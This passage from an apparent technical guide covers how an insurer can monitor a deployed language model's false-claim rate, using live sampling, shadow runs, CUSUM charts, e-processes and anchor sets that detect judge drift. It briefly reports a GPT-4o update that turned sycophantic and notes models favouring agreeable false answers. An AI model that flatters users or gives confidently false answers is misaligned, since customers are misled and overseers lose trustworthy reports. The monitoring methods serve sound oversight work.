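The false-claim rate belongs under functionality. In that category, participants said they lacked good ways to set a baseline and to decide how large a departure from it should prompt a review. They also struggled to detect drift and to get reliable reference answers for live requests. More generally, they wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods and had not agreed on how often to monitor.

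Rao and colleagues collected opinions and didn't test any monitoring methods, and few others have tested them in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic research and from vendors' claims. An insurer offered a monitoring product should therefore measure the product's sensitivity and specificity on the insurer's own live responses.

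### Sampling live responses

The most dependable way to estimate the live rate is to label a random sample of live responses from each task type, using the same procedure as in the release test. The insurer needs to log the model version, the prompt and the documents the system found, so that people can check each answer against the wording in force that day.

It can also check a targeted sample of responses that the judge flags or that carry low confidence. This finds more errors per hour of work, but the two samples can't simply be added together. Suppose the system answers 10,000 policy questions in a month, and 5% of the responses fall into the targeted group. People check 400 random responses, of which 20 happen to be in that group, and another 200 drawn at random from the rest of the group:

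| Group | Share of live responses | Checked | With a false claim | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or low confidence | 5% | 220 | 92 | 41.8% |
| All others | 95% | 380 | 4 | 1.1% |

In total, 96 of the 600 checked responses contain a false claim, or 16%. That is about five times the real rate. As in the release test, the insurer has to weight each group by its share of real requests:

0.05 × 41.8% + 0.95 × 1.1% ≈ 3.1%

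The insurer could also keep the samples apart and use only the 400 random responses, of which 12 contained a false claim (3.0%). The weighted figure is more precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 point either side, compared with 1.7 for the random sample alone. If the insurer also uses the judge's verdicts on unchecked responses, it has to correct them as it did before release.

Reweighting works only if people choose responses at random within the targeted group. If they pick the ones that look worst, the 41.8% applies only to those responses. The insurer should also decide whether to measure how often the model makes false claims or how often customers see them, since the second rate leaves out drafts that clerks caught first.

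### Complaints and late outcomes

Complaints are free to collect, but they undercount false claims because customers can complain only about errors they notice. Suppose 300 of the month's 10,000 responses contain a false claim. In 30 of them the error is obvious, such as a renewal date in the past, and half of the customers who receive these responses complain. The other 270 sound plausible, and only 1% of the customers who receive them complain. The insurer gets about 18 complaints, which would suggest an error rate of 0.18% when the actual rate is 3%.

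Complaints can fall even as errors rise. If a new version makes 400 false claims, a third more than the old one, but only ten of them are obvious, the insurer can expect about nine complaints, half as many as before.

Ratings can also favour false answers, because people like good news. A customer may rate a false answer that her policy covers floods above a correct answer that it doesn't. OpenAI found that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback can favour agreeable answers. Pop-up surveys may not help much either. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore them or respond only if they were unhappy.

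Still, users' reports led Anthropic to find and fix the problems with Claude Code. The insurer should read complaints for kinds of error that its tests don't cover, then check its random sample to see how common those errors are.

Facts that emerge later can be better evidence than a clerk's label. A customer may appeal and win, an engineer's report may show that the pipe burst before the policy began, or someone may correct a record. These outcomes take time to arrive, so the insurer has to compare batches of verdicts at the same age. If staff had reversed ten of January's 500 verdicts by the end of June, but only four of May's 500, the model hasn't necessarily improved, because May's customers have had less time to appeal. The insurer could instead compare how many verdicts from each month were reversed within 30 days of being issued.

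Appeals also reveal mostly wrong rejections, because customers have little reason to appeal when the model wrongly accepts their claims. To find wrong acceptances, staff have to re-examine a random sample of paid claims.

### Trying a new version on live requests

Before switching to a new version, the insurer can run it on copies of live requests while customers see only the current version's answers. This is often called shadow running. It avoids relying on old or invented test questions without exposing customers to the new version's errors.

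*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, suggests measuring how often two versions produce different types of outcome for the same request, such as one answering and the other abstaining. It also warns that this measure misses changes in what an answer says, so the insurer also needs to compare the content of the answers.

People don't have to check every response, because this is a paired comparison and only the questions on which the two versions' answers differ count. Suppose the insurer runs both versions on 2,000 policy questions, and their answers differ in meaning on 160. Clerks check those 160 and find that only the old version is wrong on 50 and only the new one on 30. The new version's false-claim rate is lower by

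(50 − 30) / 2,000 = 1.0 percentage point

with a 95% interval of about 0.9 points either side. This takes about 13 hours at five minutes a question, compared with 167 hours to check all 2,000. If a language model decides which answers mean the same thing, clerks should check some of the pairs it matched.

During shadow running, the new version mustn't be able to change real records, or a customer's address might be updated twice. Customers see only the old version's answers, so the test can't show how they would react to the new version or how a longer conversation with it would go.

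A staged release can test both. The insurer might give the new version to 1% of customers, then 20%, then everyone, choosing customers at random so that the groups ask similar questions. With 10,000 questions a month, the 1% stage produces only about 100 responses. If three contain false claims, the true rate could still be 8.5%, so this stage can reveal a severe decline but not a modest one. The 20% stage would produce 2,000 responses, enough for a useful comparison.

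Small early stages didn't prevent the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's trial mainly measured whether users liked the answers, and Anthropic's tests weren't sensitive enough. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised broader tests, gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before reaching more users. For the insurer, this means checking a random sample for accuracy at each stage and keeping the old version available in case it has to switch back.

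### When to measure the baseline again

The insurer doesn't have to repeat the whole release test after every change:

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The mix of familiar requests | Reweight the old rates |
| Policy wording or other facts | Correct the reference answers and test new cases on the affected topics |
| The prompt, search, tools or effort setting | Measure every task type that uses them again |
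| The model | Measure false claims and calibration again for every task type, and set new thresholds |
| The kind of customer or product | Collect and test a new random sample |
| The labelling rules or the judge | Score the old responses again under the new rules or with the new judge |

Confidence thresholds need particular care. Xie argues that a company that detects a change may have to suspend its old calibration guarantees and rebuild them. While rebuilding them, the insurer could send more disputed claims to clerks.

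*AI Assurance* (2026) describes changing the model and the prompt together as carrying the highest risk, and recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination. Separate tests can miss problems that arise only when changes are combined. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic.

The insurer can do this only if it knows about the change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer model names that include a date or version, but many also offer general names that can point to a new version without warning. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. Only two companies publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to.

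So the insurer should ask for a specific version by name and treat any change of version as a new release. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatically blocking each update until it passes the company's own tests. Even under the same name, a supplier can still change filters or other parts of the service, and Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that let outsiders verify which system they were getting. Rerunning a small fixed set of questions every week would help catch unannounced changes.

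A new baseline shouldn't replace the release limit. If the rate rises from 3.0% to 3.4%, 3.8% and then 4.2% over four versions, each increase is too small to stand out, but the fourth version is over the 4% limit the insurer set at the start.

### What the law requires

The European Union's main legal duties on accuracy and monitoring come from the AI Act and apply to uses it classes as high-risk. They aren't in force yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

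Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's level of accuracy and how they measured it. Under Article 72, they must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. Under Article 26, companies using such a system must monitor it according to those instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name can count as its provider.

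Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling home insurance claims, so the insurer's three jobs would probably fall outside these duties. Insurance, privacy and consumer law may impose others. In the United States, NIST's reports are nonbinding guidance. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act sets no maximum false-claim rate, so a company has to choose and justify its own.

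## Setting alerts for a rising false-claim rate

Suppose clerks check 100 random policy answers a day, and 3% of the system's answers contain a false claim. If a manager sets an alert for any day with six or more false answers, to catch a doubling of the rate, chance alone will set it off about once every 12 days while the rate is still 3%. With the same rule for all three task types, the insurer will get a false alert every four or five days, and staff will soon ignore the alerts.

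If the manager raises the limit to eight, false alerts fall to about one in 94 days, but the rule takes four days on average to catch a real doubling. The rule counts each day's errors separately, so seven on Monday and seven more on Tuesday would not trigger an alert, even though together they strongly suggest a change.

### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from factory inspection, carries the evidence over from one response to the next. The user picks a normal rate and a higher rate worth detecting, here 3% and 6%. A false response is twice as likely at 6% as at 3%, and a sound response is slightly less likely. The step for each response is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

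false response: ln(0.06 / 0.03) = +0.693

sound response: ln(0.94 / 0.97) = −0.031

The chart adds up the steps, but the sum never falls below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + step)

About 22 sound responses cancel one false response in the sum. Without the floor at zero, months of sound responses would push the sum far below zero, and a later rise in false responses would have to bring it all the way back up before anyone noticed the problem.

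At a true rate of 3%, the average step is about −0.010, so the sum keeps drifting back to zero. At 6% it is about +0.012, so the sum climbs. If the insurer sets the alarm at 6.9, dividing 6.9 by the average step suggests that the chart will catch a doubling after roughly 570 checked responses. That takes about 11 days at 50 a day, or 3 days at 200. (The true average is nearer 510, because the floor limits how much ground the sum can lose early on.)

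Surgeons use the same kind of chart. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues built charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon to detect a doubling in serious complications (*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, 2024). They note that charts of monthly or quarterly totals are slower, because nobody interprets them until the period ends.

### Where to set the alarm

A higher alarm level, h, gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that the average number of responses between false alarms is at least eʰ, which is about 1,000 when h is 6.9.

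That minimum holds even if responses aren't independent, as long as the chance of a false claim never exceeds 3%, whatever the earlier responses were. But Shin and colleagues warn that it can be very conservative for a CUSUM chart. If responses are independent and the rate is a steady 3%, the average gap is about 130,000 responses, or seven years at 50 a day. In the surgical study *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, an alarm level of 4.5443 guarantees an average gap of at least 94 operations, but the calculated average was 7,500.

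The insurer can therefore afford a lower alarm level. Here is how the options compare at 100 checked responses a day:

| Rule | Average responses between false alarms | Average responses to detect a rise from 3% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more errors in a day | 1,240 | 180 |
| Eight or more errors in a day | 9,400 | 400 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 4.4 | 10,600 | 300 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 6.9 | 130,000 | 510 |

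The CUSUM chart with an alarm at 4.4 has slightly fewer false alarms than the eight-error rule and detects the rise about 25% sooner. That is a useful gain, but any chart will be slow to detect a rise if few responses are labeled. If clerks check only 400 random responses a month, checking 300 takes them more than three weeks.

To choose an alarm level, the insurer can simulate thousands of streams of responses with a 3% false-claim rate, run the chart on each, and adjust the level until the average time between false alarms is long enough. It should also allow for the number of charts, because three charts that each give a false alarm every 210 days will together give one about every 70 days.

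False alarms could in principle be frequent early on even if the average gap is long. A detector that raised a false alarm at the first response half the time, and otherwise at about the 2,000th, would also average about 1,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that methods like Shin and colleagues' rule this out. If the guaranteed average gap is b responses, the chance of a false alarm within the first t is at most t/b. Setting the alarm at 6.9 makes b 1,000, so the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 responses is at most 10%.

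### When the baseline is uncertain or the questions change

The insurer's normal rate of 3% is an estimate from 12 false responses in 400, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 5.2%. If the true rate is 4%, the chart with an alarm at 4.4 will go off about every 1,500 responses instead of every 10,600, even though nothing has changed since release. The guaranteed minimum won't hold either, because it assumes a rate of 3% or less.

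Setting a chart's assumed rates too high makes it slow to detect a rise. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, simulated a rise from 10% to 20%. A CUSUM chart designed for those rates detected it after 44 observations on average. A chart with both rates set 10 points too high took 497, because it was designed for a normal rate of 20%.

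Ross and colleagues' method needs no baseline. After each observation, it splits the record into "before" and "after" at many different points and uses an exact test to check whether the error rate is higher in the later part. When the rate rose from 10% to 30% after 300 observations, the method took about 21 more observations to detect the rise, against 19 or 20 for a CUSUM chart given the right rates. When the rise came after only 50 observations, detection took about 42 more, because there was less earlier data to compare against. They didn't test detection at starting rates as low as the insurer's.

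A simpler precaution is to set the chart's normal rate at the release limit of 4% and watch for a rise to 8%. A system at or below its limit will then seldom set off the alarm. However, with the alarm threshold at 4.4, detecting a rise from 3% to 6% takes about 600 responses, twice as many as before.

The mix of questions can also set off an alarm. The surgeons' charts deal with this by giving each operation its own expected risk, and the insurer can do the same for questions. If p is the expected chance of a false claim and the chart is watching for a doubling of the odds, the steps are

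false response: ln( 2 / (1 + p) )

sound response: −ln(1 + p)

For a simple question with a 2% error rate, a false answer adds 0.673 to the sum and a correct one subtracts 0.020. For a hard question with a 15% error rate, a false answer adds 0.553 and a correct one subtracts 0.140. A month with many hard questions will produce more errors, but the sum won't climb unless the model does worse than expected on those questions. Customers still receive the extra errors, so the insurer also needs to compare the overall error rate with its release limit.

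### Tests that stay valid however often you look

Many teams would instead run an ordinary significance test on the latest responses and repeat it whenever new ones arrive. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance rises above the 5% intended for a single test, as it does when the release test is repeated.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a z-test at the 5% level on a moving window, after every new observation, to check whether a judge's scores had shifted relative to human scores. On streams where nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. On streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change.

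An e-process avoids the problem. It works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The insurer starts with an imaginary $1. Each false response doubles its money, and each sound one takes away 3.1%. If the true rate is still 3%, the bet is exactly fair:

0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969 = 1.00

By Ville's inequality, a player in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long they play. So if the insurer raises the alarm at $20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if someone checks after every response.

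The logarithm of the money is the same running sum as on the CUSUM chart, but without the floor, so the bet is slow to detect a late change. After 1,000 responses at a 3% rate, the insurer would typically have less than a hundredth of a cent left. If the rate then doubled, the money would take about 1,050 responses to reach $20, compared with about 250 from a fresh start. A CUSUM chart reacts faster because it in effect tops the money back up to $1 whenever it falls below that, but it will eventually give a false alarm.

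An e-process therefore suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether a new version does worse than the old one during a staged release. A CUSUM chart is better for open-ended monitoring. Varying the e-process's bets according to past results can also reduce its losses during a long period with no rise in the false-claim rate.

### Using the judge to save labels

Human labels limit how quickly any of these methods can work. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number needed by applying prediction-powered inference to a live stream. It works like this:

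1. At each step, people label a few responses and a judge labels many more.
2. The human labels correct the judge's average error, as they did before release.
3. The method calculates a lower limit for the average error rate since monitoring began. The limit stays valid however often anyone checks it.
4. It raises the alarm when that lower limit is above an upper limit for the baseline rate plus a tolerance.

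The judge doesn't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold. A poor judge only delays the alarm.

In one experiment, the researchers monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with one correct label and 15 judge labels per step. From step 200 they gave it harder questions, and its true average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when the method used only the correct labels. The alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with the weakest judge.

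The judge shortened a delay of 250 steps by 30, and a better judge might save more. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is far more than most companies would accept. A stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

The method also tracks the average since release, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose the insurer's rate is 3% for 10,000 responses and then doubles. The overall average won't pass 4% until after another 5,000 responses, even if the insurer labels every one. This method can show whether a system has exceeded its limit since release, but a CUSUM chart is better at detecting a recent rise in the rate.

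Signals that need no labels would take even less work to monitor, but Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested several and found that none gave a reliable early warning across models. The tests used 100-turn conversations where models had to track things like budgets and stock. When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. The consistency and logical coherence of their answers fell much less, and repeated answers became more similar.

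The models were older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3 70B, and some of the signals were complete for only one of them. Still, an insurer that watched only whether answers agreed with each other could miss a collapse like this. Şenol also found that one 100-turn conversation can reveal only a very large drop, so the insurer should combine results from many conversations.

### Telling a worse system from a changed judge

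If a judge labels the claims without ongoing human correction, a rising rate may mean that the judge has changed. The supplier may have replaced the model behind it, or someone edited its instructions. Most of *Who Drifted* is about how to tell a change in the judge from a real rise in false claims.

Li's monitoring system uses a cheap judge to score every response and a stronger one to score a sample. It runs a separate e-process for each combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing. When Li made the responses slightly worse in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the change, even when the strong judge scored 30% of responses. Separate monitors detected it with the same amount of judging, though not in every run.

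The insurer would have the same problem. If flood questions are a tenth of its policy questions and their false-claim rate doubles from 3% to 6%, the pooled rate rises only to 3.3%. But each extra chart needs its own labels and adds false alarms, so it makes sense to chart separately only the topics where errors would do the most harm.

To detect changes in the judge, Li adds an anchor set of 200 fixed responses with human labels. After every five live responses, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and a second group of e-processes tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. Because the anchors and their labels never change, only a change in the judge can affect this gap, and a decline in the live system can't.

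If the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, or within a set number of responses after it, Li's rule blames the judge. Otherwise it blames the system. Li tested the rule on 1,498 assistant answers and 1,498 summaries, in streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. With a waiting period of up to 300 items, it gave these results:

| What changed | Correct verdicts, assistant answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
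|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| The system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| The judge, replaced by a newer model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge, given stricter instructions (half the runs also had a worse system) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

(The abstract gives the last figure as 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover only 120 runs.)

The newer judge was slightly more lenient, and detecting this with the anchors typically took about 500 items. A standard change detector, which Li had tuned to a similar false-alarm rate, detected the same change in only 8% of runs on the assistant answers and 40% on the summaries. The results with anchors depend on how many there are and how often the judge scores them. With 50 anchors and one scored every 20 items, the change of judge was detected in only 7% of runs. In a separate test with a harsher judge, this smaller set-up wrongly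 attributed the change to the system in at least 80% of runs.

A harsher judge causes false alarms about the system, but a more lenient judge may be worse for the insurer because it can hide a real rise in false claims. The anchor e-processes therefore have to test for changes in both directions.

The full set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A cheaper version cost 21% as much but missed most declines in the system. Neither figure includes the cost of the human labels for the anchors.

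When both the judge and the system have changed, the rule is designed to attribute the change to the judge. Because the system may also have changed, the insurer has to correct the judge and then check the system again. The anchors also combine all topics, so a change in the judge on only one topic is less likely to show up.

The insurer already has human labels from its release test, and a set of 100 false and 100 sound responses from that test would work better than 200 taken at random. At a 3% rate, only about six of the random 200 would be false, too few to show that the judge had begun to miss errors. When policy wording changes, someone has to update the labels or replace the affected anchors. Otherwise, the insurer will mistake out-of-date labels for a change in the judge.

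Clerks can also change their standards. Adding a few old responses to their queue each week, without marking them as old, provides the same check.

### Alerts for overconfidence

The overall false-claim rate can stay the same while the model's confidence becomes less reliable. In the earlier test on disputed claims, the model gave 95% confidence to three-fifths of its verdicts, and 14% of those were wrong. On 1,000 disputes, that would mean 84 errors among the 600 confident verdicts and 144 among the rest, or 228 in total. If a new version made 168 errors among the 600 confident verdicts and 60 among the rest, the total would still be 228. But staff who had learned to read "95%" as 86% would now be relying on verdicts that were right only 72% of the time.

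Xie lists calibration and the error rates of particular groups among the things worth monitoring. The simplest alert for calibration is a CUSUM chart of errors among high-confidence answers only. To detect a rise in the error rate from 14% to 28%, the chart adds 0.693 for each wrong verdict and subtracts 0.178 for each right one. With an alarm at 4.4, it detects the change after about 60 confident verdicts and gives a false alarm about once in 2,000 confident verdicts. It works faster than the chart for policy questions because errors are more common. The insurer can't wait for appeals to show which verdicts were wrong, so staff would have to re-examine a random sample of confident verdicts soon after the model gives them.

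The formula for questions of different difficulty can cover all the confidence levels at once. The insurer sets p, the expected error rate, to 1 minus the corrected confidence, so p is 14% for a verdict with 86% confidence. The sum rises by 0.562 if that verdict is wrong and falls by 0.131 if it is right. For a verdict with 55% confidence, the sum rises by 0.322 if the verdict is wrong and falls by 0.372 if it is right. The sum climbs when the model is wrong more often than its confidence implies.

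Tracking the share of answers above the confidence threshold also helps, and it takes no labels. In the threshold example, 30% of policy questions went to clerks. If that falls to 15% in a week, the questions may have become easier, or the model may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. It is worth labeling some extra high-confidence answers that day to help show which.

### What to do after an alarm

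Xie mentions recalibration, auditing, human review, a fallback system and suspending a feature as possible responses to an alarm, but doesn't say when to use each. The order in which a company tries them matters, because rolling back a system that works disrupts the service without fixing the fault.

Before anyone investigates, the insurer has to decide whether to keep the system running. If the false-claim rate on policy questions has risen by 3 percentage points and each error costs $10, the extra errors cost about 30 cents per question. A clerk costs $8 per question, so the system can usually stay on for a few days. The same rise on disputed claims would cost $150 per verdict, three times the cost of a clerk's time, so those claims should go to clerks straight away.

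Then someone should check the judge. If the anchor scores have moved, people need to relabel recent responses before anyone changes the system. Even if the anchor scores look normal, a person should read the false responses that triggered the alert. If the false-claim rate has doubled, there are typically fewer than 20 of these, and they may all quote the same out-of-date document.

After an alarm, the insurer needs to find where the errors are. The surgeons' charts mark the period between the last time the sum was zero and the alarm, which shows roughly when the trouble began. The insurer can compare that period with its log of changes, and break down the errors by task type, topic, language and document. If it looks at 20 groups, one will probably look bad by chance, so it should check new responses from any group it suspects.

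Estimating the current rate also requires new responses. The responses that set off the alarm will overstate the rate, because an unlucky run makes an alarm more likely. If 24 of 400 new random responses are false, the 95% interval is 4.1% to 8.8%, which confirms that the rate is above the release limit.

If the system changed around that time, the insurer should run the old and new versions on the same requests and compare them in pairs. What it does next depends on what it finds:

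| What the checks show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Only the judge has changed | Correct the judge and rescore recent responses |
| The errors come from one topic or document | Fix the source, and send that topic to clerks until new tests pass |
| The new version does worse than the old one on the same requests | Roll back |
| The questions are harder, but the rate for each kind is unchanged | Update the expected rates, and restrict the system if the overall rate is above the release limit |
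| The model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy | Send more answers to clerks until staff have refitted the correction and the threshold |
| New responses show a normal rate | Record a false alarm |

After any of these, the chart restarts from zero. The insurer should set a new baseline only when it understands the change and the new rate is within the release limit. It should also decide in advance who can restrict the system or roll it back, including at weekends.

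### Errors too serious to wait for a trend

A CUSUM chart treats all errors alike. The sum rises by 0.693 whether the system gives a wrong office phone number or tells a family that their empty house is insured against fire when it isn't. With the alarm at 4.4, it takes at least seven false responses to raise the sum from zero to the alarm.

The insurer therefore needs a short list of errors that someone must deal with the same day, even if they happen only once. It might include telling customers that they have cover they lack, revealing another customer's records and wrongly rejecting a large claim. Anyone who sees such an error, whether a clerk, a customer or someone reading the judge's flags, should be able to report it directly to a person with the power to switch off that part of the service. That person should first contact the customer, then search the logs for the same mistake, since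 an error that comes from a faulty document has probably reached other people.

It is better to catch the worst errors before the response goes out. Schirmer and colleagues tested a simple monitor that raises an alarm when a checking model's score crosses a single cutoff, set to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. On mathematics problems and harmful conversations, it was competitive with more complex monitors that use e-processes. It also raised the alarm earlier, on average about halfway through a wrong solution. But it worked much less well when the checking model was poorly suited to the task.

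*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a CUSUM method to detect where in a single response a model starts making things up. When the method caught an invented passage, it did so 11 to 13 tokens after the passage began, on average. A customer who sees the text as the model writes it could read "yes, you're covered" before then. For questions about cover, the insurer should hold back the whole answer until the check is finished.

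Such a check will also stop some sound answers. If it stops 1% of them and the system handles 10,000 questions a month, clerks will have to review about 100 extra answers a month, at a cost of $800. That is a small expense if it prevents even one family from going without fire cover.
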